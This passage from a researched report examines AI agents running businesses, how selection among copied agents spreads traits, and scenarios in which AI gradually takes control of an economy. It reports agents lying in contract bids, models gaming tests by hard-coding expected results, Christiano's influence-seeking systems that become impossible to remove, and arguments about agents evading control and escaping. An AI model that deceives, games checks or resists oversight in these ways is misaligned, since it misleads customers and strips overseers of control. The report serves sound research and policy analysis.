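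Andon Labs then tried something larger, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 to run the shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report, gives an early loss of about $13,000 and says Luna estimated that the store would break even at about $500 a day, half of which would go to rent. The store was still losing money in September, when SFGate visited and found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

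A physical shop has costs that an online agent avoids, so Luna's losses don't mean that every agent business would fail. But they show that agents can spread while losing money if somebody is willing to cover the losses. Claudius had shops in three cities before it could reliably make a profit. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within about a year.

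### Finding customers

In the run vmxd describes, the agent's goals included "Create live proposal batch #265" and compiling lists of possible customers. The agent was busy, but nobody had asked for its proposals. vmxd argues that a wallet only lets an agent spend money, and that the hard part is finding someone who wants to pay it.

A longer trial had a similar result. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set up six agents that were meant to pay their own costs by earning money on the open internet, with a starting balance of $600. None earned enough before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had compiled. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

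At first the researchers woke an agent every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. They fixed this easily, and also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation and unprompted activity. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but still couldn't earn enough to cover their costs. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at solving a problem someone gives it but much worse at finding problems it could solve to support itself. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents ran on, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the models that now do best on the Remote Labor Index.

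### Identity checks

Many websites require a phone number, a CAPTCHA, or proof of identity, so people had to create accounts for the OpenLife agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, also reports that the models tested on RepliBench had particular difficulty with identity verification.

This obstacle is serious for an agent acting alone but much smaller for one with a human partner, who could open accounts for hundreds of copies. The partner might do this for a share of the profits, and might also be held responsible for what the copies did.

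### Reliability and fraud

An agent that runs a business for months has many chances to make an expensive mistake. If it has a 1% chance of a ruinous error each day, it has only a 40% chance of getting through 90 days. Memory is one weak point. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance rules it had written.

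Running short of money can make an agent even less reliable. Automaton switches to a cheaper model to save money, which makes it less capable when it most needs to earn. An agent with no legal identity may also be unable to borrow to get through a bad month, as a human business can.

Agents are also easy to cheat. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said an employee had tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that the agent had already promised a discount. An agent with a surplus of $20 a day would need ten days to save that much. Slashdot reports that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running a vending machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. In the OpenLife trial, one agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking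 the sender.

An agent with many copies is a more profitable target for fraud, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. A thief could empty hundreds of wallets with the same message. But copies can also share defences. After one OpenLife agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for freelance work, the group flagged it so the others wouldn't have to discover the fraud themselves.

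## What traits do markets favour when successful agents are copied?

Copying profitable agents spreads the traits that made them profitable, along with any other traits they happen to have. In the clearest experiment so far, a simulated market charged agents for the length of their output and never checked their answers. After 25 rounds, nine in ten answers were wrong, although wrong answers earned nothing extra and no agent knew the payment rules. Researchers disagree about whether the same process could produce agents that escape human control.

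### The conditions for selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must vary, later members must inherit traits from earlier ones, and some variants must propagate faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, since none depends on genes.

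An agent can inherit traits through its prompts, its tools or its weights:

| What is inherited | Where variation comes from | Why some variants spread faster |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the agent's written instructions | People or models rewrite them | Owners reuse the prompts of agents that earn more |
| Tools and other harness code | Developers add, remove and edit them | Other developers adopt the tools that finish more jobs |
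| Fine-tuned weights, which come from training a finished model further | Developers train on different examples | Users download the version that does best on their work |

Traits can spread even if agents don't copy themselves. If a company imitates a rival's successful prompt, the prompt's traits spread just as they would through offspring.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

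Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's level of the trait, and w is the number of agents it leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it is still running. Δz is the average difference in z between those successors and the agent, E means an average over all agents, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures how much the copying process tends to change the trait.

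Suppose half of a population of agents check their work and half don't. Checking takes time, so the checkers leave an average of 0.9 successors each and the others leave 1.1. The covariance between checking and number of successors is −0.05, and the share of checkers falls from 50% to 45% in one generation. The calculation is the same whether customers dislike checking or have never thought about it.

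### An arithmetic market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population of 20 agents that met Lewontin's conditions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each error. Another had no fine for errors but charged one unit for each token of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. To make the new agent's prompt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

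To break even, an agent had to be 80% accurate in the market with fines, and use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the market that charged for tokens. The first agents were far from meeting either requirement. The average one lost more than 200 units a round in either market, which would bankrupt it in about five rounds.

The researchers ran each version ten times, along with a neutral version without money. In the neutral version, they replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

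| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral version was included to measure the second term of the Price equation, which here is any change caused by Claude's rewriting rather than by selection. Accuracy rose to 67% in this version, possibly because of Claude's habits as a rewriter, but with ten runs the rise could be due to chance. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore come from the rewriting, even though its final accuracy was significantly higher than the neutral version's. The collapse to 10% is better evidence of selection because the rewriting seemed to raise accuracy.

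#### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell because it was tied to token use, which the market charged for. Claude gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out the steps, which takes more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. In this market, the agents that used more tokens were mostly the accurate ones, and they left fewer successors.

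The prompts that survived to the last rounds included "Double-check your calculations" in the market with fines and "Silence is mandatory" in the market that charged for tokens.

No agent could have planned the shift towards terseness, because the agents had no memory, no feedback and no information that they could go bankrupt. The rewriting instructions didn't mention the payment rules. An investigator who examined any one agent for bad intentions would have found only that it did its calculations tersely. To explain why so many agents had become terse, the investigator would have to look at which ones the market had removed.

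The market that charged for tokens also became much less diverse. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. Agents that share a founder are more likely to share a weakness.

#### Would a real market do this?

Real customers would soon stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a simple task on purpose, used only one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. They didn't test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors, which would be closer to how most businesses work.

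Their averages allow a rough estimate of how such a market would behave. On each problem, the careful agents used 283 more tokens than the terse ones and made 0.84 fewer errors. If customers fined an agent the price of 500 tokens for each error they caught, careful agents would earn more only if customers caught at least two-thirds of the errors. With a fine of 5,000 tokens, catching about 7% would be enough. Customers can easily catch that share of errors in arithmetic, but perhaps not in legal research or medical advice, and nearly every operator pays for tokens whether or not errors are caught.

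### Competition and deception

Dishonesty can also be profitable when nobody checks agents' claims. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timescales. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. It also played an auditor, which could see the profiles and counted false claims.

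After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the setting that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite. Its abilities hadn't changed, but it made more false claims.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", roughly one that rivals can't displace once it is common. This claim is too strong for their experiment, because each agent revised its instructions only once, and nobody removed the losers or copied the winners. The agents were also dishonest from the start, making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bidding sessions when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more but hardly changed how often they won, so the revised instructions may have helped partly by making the bids more persuasive in other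 ways.

Training can have a similar effect on a model's weights. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation. The models did this even when they were explicitly told to be truthful. The gains were small, but a small advantage is enough for selection to spread a trait if the advantage lasts for many generations.

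### What wins jobs

Competition also rewards traits other than deception. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform where agents could either bid for work or spend a round training. Clients chose among agents by price and public reputation. The simulation did not copy or remove agents, but its results show which agents would have had the most money to pay for copies.

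Underbidding worked well. Among eight models, gpt-oss-120b won the largest market share, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 came second with 14% and charged considerably more. But the simulation left out the cost of computing power, and an agent paying for its own inference might go bankrupt at gpt-oss-120b's prices.

Changing the platform's rules changed the agents' behaviour. When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents trained less and undercut each other, and the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of the budget. When pay depended on the quality of the work, clients got about twice as much value as under flat fees, by the researchers' measure. Under flat fees, bad work still damaged an agent's reputation, but this was a weaker incentive than losing money on the job.

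Chiu and colleagues also tested which skills helped. They prompted some agents to assess their own strengths, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. Each of these agents took 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents running on the same model with a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Customers would presumably welcome all three skills, but the researchers point out that the same skills could help an agent manipulate its reputation or drive out competitors by selling at a loss, though they didn't study either behaviour.

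An agent that can take several jobs at once behaves much like several copies, and the simulation suggests that this concentrates the market. A single agent could dominate when there was only one type of job. With 64 types, agents found separate niches, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.24.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish agents, by which he means agents whose behaviour helps their traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and so are the terse calculators, which went on collecting fees for useless answers.

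Hendrycks's argument starts from the pressure on companies and armed forces to use whichever agents work best. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will sometimes do better and should rarely do worse. Rivals copy it, people get used to leaving it unsupervised, and it becomes harder to remove. Hendrycks adds that one responsible developer can't prevent this, because less constrained agents from other developers would outcompete its products. It could also happen quickly, since agents can go through many generations within one human generation.

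The weak point in this argument is the assumption that agents with more options get copied more. Breaking rules also gives customers, courts and regulators reasons to remove an agent, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each law-abiding agent spawns an average of 0.10 copies a week and each rule-breaker spawns 0.15. If enforcement removes an extra 2% of the rule-breakers each week, their weekly growth rate is still 0.03 higher, and they go from 1% of the population to half of it in about three years. If enforcement removes an extra 8%, their growth rate is 0.03 lower, and they gradually disappear.

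Selection can therefore favour honest agents, as it favoured accurate ones when errors were expensive. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if people catch too little of the harmful behaviour to cancel out its advantages. That may well be true in some markets, particularly where the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

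*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why the researchers also expect trouble from breeding. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't help the animals escape, whereas developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control. The release also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours the variants best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want reproduction to stay under complete, central human control.

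The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July with a letter titled *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the case at greater length. He argues that evolution produces selfish creatures when nobody controls which of them reproduce. Companies, regulators and customers all want obedient AI systems, so selection currently favours obedience. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

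Müller and colleagues had already objected that nobody controls the copying of open-weight models, and that different users may select for virality, for evading filters or for skill at cyberattacks. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced dog breeds, and a criminal who selects agents for cyberattacks is breeding them for a human purpose. The result may be harmful, but Boudry attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

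Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite the self-copying experiments of Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues as signs that an ecosystem could soon become possible, though they concede that this self-copying did not evolve. Given the stakes, they think governments should act before the danger is certain.

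In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testing is limited to outward behaviour but says the same was true of animal breeding for thousands of years. He also objects to calling current models deceptive. A moth has deceptive markings because they helped its ancestors survive, he argues, but a model's false statements don't affect whether it gets copied.

### What divides the two sides?

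They agree about ecosystems. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks somebody will probably release one eventually. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry is more optimistic about what would happen after a release, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades.

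They disagree mainly about whether people stay in control as long as they choose which agents to copy. This involves two separate assumptions: that people who select agents get the traits they want, and that the agents remain controllable even when they lack those traits.

The arithmetic market is strong evidence against the assumption that people get what they want. People wrote its payment rules, so by Boudry's definition it was a case of breeding, yet the 10% accuracy served no one's purpose. His claim that the harms of domesticated AI come from human intentions doesn't fit this case, in which the breeder didn't measure something that mattered.

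But the terse calculators made no attempt to escape, and anyone could have switched them off. Similarly, dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, but the dogs stayed under human control. Selection among agents would threaten human control only if the traits that people pay for were correlated with resistance to control, as token use was with accuracy.

Nobody has measured that correlation, but there is some evidence for it. Customers want agents that keep working on a difficult task, and OpenAI named persistence as one of the causes of the July 2026 break-ins. Chess programs are weak evidence against the correlation because they can only choose moves.

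Boudry also expects selfish drives to take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, which might be true if evolution had to build them from nothing. But Claude could already answer without showing its working, so selection only had to favour prompts that brought this out, and 25 rounds were enough. Boudry says that language models readily produce deceptive text where the context calls for it, because they learned from people. Selection among prompts might therefore make deception common quite quickly. A market that copied the winning bidders in Ying and colleagues' experiment and removed the losers would also create the link between deception and copying that Boudry says is missing.

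His best counterargument is that developers retrain models that they catch deceiving people. This domestication reduces deception, but it leaves a larger share of deceivers that the tests are bad at finding. Suppose that out of 10,000 variants, 100 deceive in obvious ways and ten in subtle ways, and that each round of testing removes 90% of the obvious deceivers and 20% of the subtle ones. After two rounds, about seven of the 110 deceptive variants are left, and six of those are subtle.

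The two categories also overlap. In the arithmetic market, people chose the payment rules, but no one looked at an agent before copying it. The same would be true of a company that automatically copies its most profitable agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole agent system's capacity to evolve, as well as what its model can do.

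### Would escaped copies evolve?

Agents that copied themselves outside human control would not necessarily evolve, because selection requires variation. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file produces an exact duplicate. A lineage that spreads only this way can't adapt, even as it grows.

Hintze therefore tested language models that train their offspring from scratch. The simplest has about 1.2 million parameters and has learned to produce a single text, a 1,791-byte program. As in von Neumann's design, the text has two uses. A computer runs it to build and train a new model, and the new model learns to reproduce it. Because a language model picks each character partly at random, it sometimes makes a mistake, which its offspring inherit.

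Over three generations, with 20 offspring in each, 43 of the 60 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors that broke the program, so none of them reproduced. Hintze then gave the program comments, which the computer ignores, so that an error there would do no damage. One model produced a working offspring with a miscopied word in a comment, and all 20 of that offspring's children carried the same mistake. In larger populations, selection improved the replicators and adapted them to narrow niches. It also lowered their error rate, and a model that made no errors would stop evolving.

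Writing such a program takes a capable model. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but none of the smaller models Hintze ran locally did.

Reproducing a capable model like this takes much more computation. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, by training the offspring on text that the parent generated. Each copy needed billions of tokens and days of processor time, and it learned only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze thinks the method is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models. Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy on text that it inherits and alters would take less computation, but Hintze didn't test this.

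This limit applies to weights, but other parts of an agent can vary too. All the agents in the arithmetic market ran on the same weights and evolved through their prompts alone. An escaped lineage could do the same if its copies rewrote their instructions or added to the notes they inherited, which takes almost no resources. Changes to a prompt are also much less likely to be fatal than changes to program code. All 17 errors in Hintze's original program were fatal, whereas every agent in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment still submitted an answer in every round, however Claude had rewritten its prompt.

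## How can AI agents gain control of an economy through ordinary adoption?

AI agents could come to run most of an economy without escaping, copying themselves or breaking a law, if firms keep handing them decisions because their rivals have. This had not happened by late 2026. Agents did much of the programming at some companies, often with no person approving each step, but people at the leading AI companies still made the decisions that would be hardest to undo.

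Suppose two wholesalers sell the same machine parts. One lets an agent agree prices with suppliers overnight. The other loses customers because its manager takes two days to approve each order, so it lets an agent place orders under $1,000 without approval, and a year later orders under $100,000. Its suppliers now get most of their messages from agents, so they use agents to reply. When the manager retires, the firm doesn't replace her. Nobody has done anything wrong, and prices have probably fallen. But after ten years nobody at either firm has negotiated a contract, and if the owners disliked what the agents were buying, they would need another agent to explain the purchases.

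### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways people could lose control of a world full of useful AI systems.

One way follows from machine learning's method of trying many strategies and keeping those that score well. This works for goals that someone can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crimes, but not for helping the voter decide whom she ought to support or preventing crimes that nobody reports. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between progress on these two kinds of goals. Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures. The simulated market that charged for tokens and got wrong answers is a small example.

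People could correct the measures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them to work out. They would then leave that job to AI systems too, which would again aim at something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

Christiano's other worry is that training could produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is how it gains influence, so its scores would look like those of a system whose only goal was to do the job. It would then gain influence by being useful, for example by earning money for its owners or giving advice that people keep returning for. Its incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off such failures, leaving people with capable systems that they couldn't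 remove.

He didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. There is now evidence of a milder problem. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems. This supports the premise that training can reward something other than the intended goal. But pursuing a good score is different from pursuing lasting influence, and the agents in the July 2026 break-ins were mostly pursuing the score.

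### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which no single system is to blame. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and it turns out to be able to do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading mainly with each other and with robotic manufacturers, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

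People get cheap goods and generous redundancy payments. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or just keeping people happy. Lawsuits fail because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. The firms eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

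Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks keep up by automating and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax theirs to compete. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure doesn't depend on who carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. Correcting or shutting down one AI system, or one company, would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

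The three stories end the same way, but this is weak evidence because the same person wrote them all. A good objection to them is that a firm whose agents really served its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and produce just as cheaply. Its shareholders need air and water too, so the firm would seem to have no reason to use these up.

A firm run by AI agents might overuse the water supply because its objectives came out of training on business results, and nobody knows exactly what they are. It might also do so because no single firm can protect the supply, and one that limits its use loses ground to competitors that don't. This second kind of overuse could happen even if the agents were perfectly obedient. But governments already regulate similar problems through pollution and fishing laws, with mixed success, so this scenario also depends on regulators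 failing to keep up.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, look at why institutions serve people at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
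3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

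The most original idea, in the second step, is that being needed gives people some protection. An employer who needs workers has to pay them enough to turn up, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has some reason to keep them content. This safeguard is easy to overlook because it has always existed. A strike works only if it disrupts something, so people whose jobs agents already do couldn't use one.

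The podcast host Robert Wiblin, in his introduction to an August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, says that people who have nothing to contribute to the economy might only be able to campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. He says democracies full of such campaigners might then be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties.

The accounts differ most in what would prevent the outcome:

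| Account | What drives the loss of control | Must an AI system seek influence? | Would agents that do what their owners intend prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Trial and error favours whatever people can measure | No | Largely |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | Useful systems gain trust and later abuse it | Yes | Yes |
| Critch | Firms compete to produce more | No | Only if competition also eases |
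| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | No |

### How fast could automated firms take over a market?

All three accounts rely on competition, and its speed depends on how much faster automated firms grow than others. Let A be the sales of automated firms and H the sales of firms that people run. If H grows at a rate g per year and A at g + d, the ratio of the two changes only with d:

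A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(dt)

Here A₀ and H₀ are the sales at the start. When automated firms have 1% of the market, A/H is 1/99. When they have half, it is 1. The ratio therefore has to grow 99-fold, which takes

t = ln(99)/d ≈ 4.6/d years

| Extra growth per year (d) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 10% | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 20% | 12 | 23 | 34 |
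| 50% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 13.6 |

At 5%, a country would have several generations to change its laws, but at 50% it would have about nine years. Automated firms would still look like a small minority for the first half of those nine years.

Human-run firms' sales wouldn't necessarily fall. If their sales grow by 2% a year and those of automated firms by 52%, the human-run firms sell about 20% more after nine years, while their market share drops from 99% to half. This requires the whole market to more than double. In a market of fixed size, their sales would halve.

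Few groups of firms could sustain an advantage as large as 50% a year for a decade. But the formula leaves out firms that switch to automation, as the wholesaler did when it dropped its approvals. If a fifth of the remaining human-run firms automated each year, half the market would be automated in about three years, even if automated firms grew no faster than the others. Firms can also switch back if their agents perform poorly.

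Much of the pressure to take people out of the work comes from the time agents spend waiting for them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., Apollo Research, 2026) quotes a report by Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Halving the wait would make such a session about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other half would then triple its speed, to five times the original. Each equal cut in waiting brings a bigger gain than the one before, so a firm that has already removed most human approvals has the strongest reason to remove the rest. Its sales wouldn't grow fivefold, though, because it would still have to find customers and materials.

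### How much do people delegate to agents?

The broadest figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The company had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, the actions that its customers' agents requested, such as running a program or sending a message. Nearly half were for software engineering, while sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

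About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents take many actions, and if each independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 55% chance of doing at least one thing it couldn't undo.

People supervised difficult work less closely. They had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching and stepped in when something went wrong, which is plausible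 but hard to confirm from the counts alone.

These figures cover one company's models. They count actions rather than decisions or money, so a programming job with hundreds of small edits counts for far more than a single large purchase. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also couldn't see whether a person checked an agent's work later.

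AI companies have gone much further in using agents for their own work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that agents do and how well the company oversees them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which summarises the main results, reports that Claude was leading 26% of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that the company measured.

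For a share to rise from 1% to 26% in six months, d in the formula above would have to be about 700% a year. No group of firms outgrows its rivals at that rate. A firm can change how it works much faster than it can win other firms' customers, so switching is probably the more important part of this route.

Human review hasn't kept pace with agents' work. About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August, according to Mint, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, blocking about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged some 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about one record in a million, or fewer. This figure covers only monitoring for harmful behaviour, not employees' checks on the work of agents they supervise.

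People at these companies still choose the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues think agents may soon take over some of these decisions too. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators had extensive access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

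AI companies are also a poor guide to other firms, because they build the agents and know them best. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri, 2026) covers the wider economy, but it measures preconditions such as robots, computing power and energy, and states that it doesn't directly measure full delegation to agents. None of these sources estimates d or counts how many purchases, loans or dismissals agents decide.

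### Owners, customers and courts

The law gives people a strong position. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that an agent can't own assets, make a binding agreement or receive a payment directly. Xu adds that even an agent that operates through a shell company depends on human directors. If agents make firms more profitable, the extra profit goes to people. Shareholders can replace a firm's managers, and voters can tax its profits.

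Christiano anticipated this objection by distinguishing wealth on paper from effective control over resources. He imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. An owner who learns about the business only from agents can choose only among the options they present. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned each person's AI agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the agents' influence in the trial depends on how often people would have chosen that option anyway.

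Ownership also protects only people who own assets, so those who live mainly on wages would need owners or governments to share the proceeds. The legal barrier could also disappear. Xu considers agents' dependence on people a defect and proposes giving them their own digital identities and wallets so they can trade without a human intermediary.

Customers can refuse to deal with automated firms, and courts can make those firms pay for their agents' mistakes. Both would reduce d, and if d became negative, automated firms would lose market share. These pressures already restrain firms when a mistake has an identifiable victim. Critch's point about consumer harm applies to competition law, but a customer injured by a faulty product can sue even if the product was cheap. Refusal works less well when each person bears only a little of the harm or the harm comes later. A shopper can avoid a store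 run by an agent, but can't easily find out whether agents chose the store's suppliers, and a shopper who does refuse pays the higher price alone.

### Would obedient agents be enough?

Firms want reliable tools that follow instructions, and an agent that didn't would soon lose its budget. Like Boudry's argument about breeding, this is a good reason to expect selection for obedience. People who understand the work also remain valuable. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic found that success depended on how well a person understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as a programmer.

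Obedient AI agents would do much to address Christiano's concern about influence-seeking systems, provided that firms could distinguish obedience from good behaviour under observation. Obedience wouldn't address Kulveit and colleagues' concern about AI replacing human labour, because an obedient agent replaces a worker just as completely as a disobedient one. Even if every firm's agents did exactly what it asked, their combined effect could leave most people without bargaining power.

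An obedient agent also needs someone who knows what to ask for and can tell whether the agent has done it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens these abilities. Users who get many permission requests stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers begin to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people lose skills they no longer practise, and beginners may never acquire them.

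The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Some of the new evidence is weaker than the old, since it includes users' own reports of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues think better design could help, and they recommend rotating overseers, adding pauses before important approvals and making sure staff keep practising the underlying work. These measures take time, so a firm under pressure from faster rivals has a reason to skip them.

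### Past automation and public resistance

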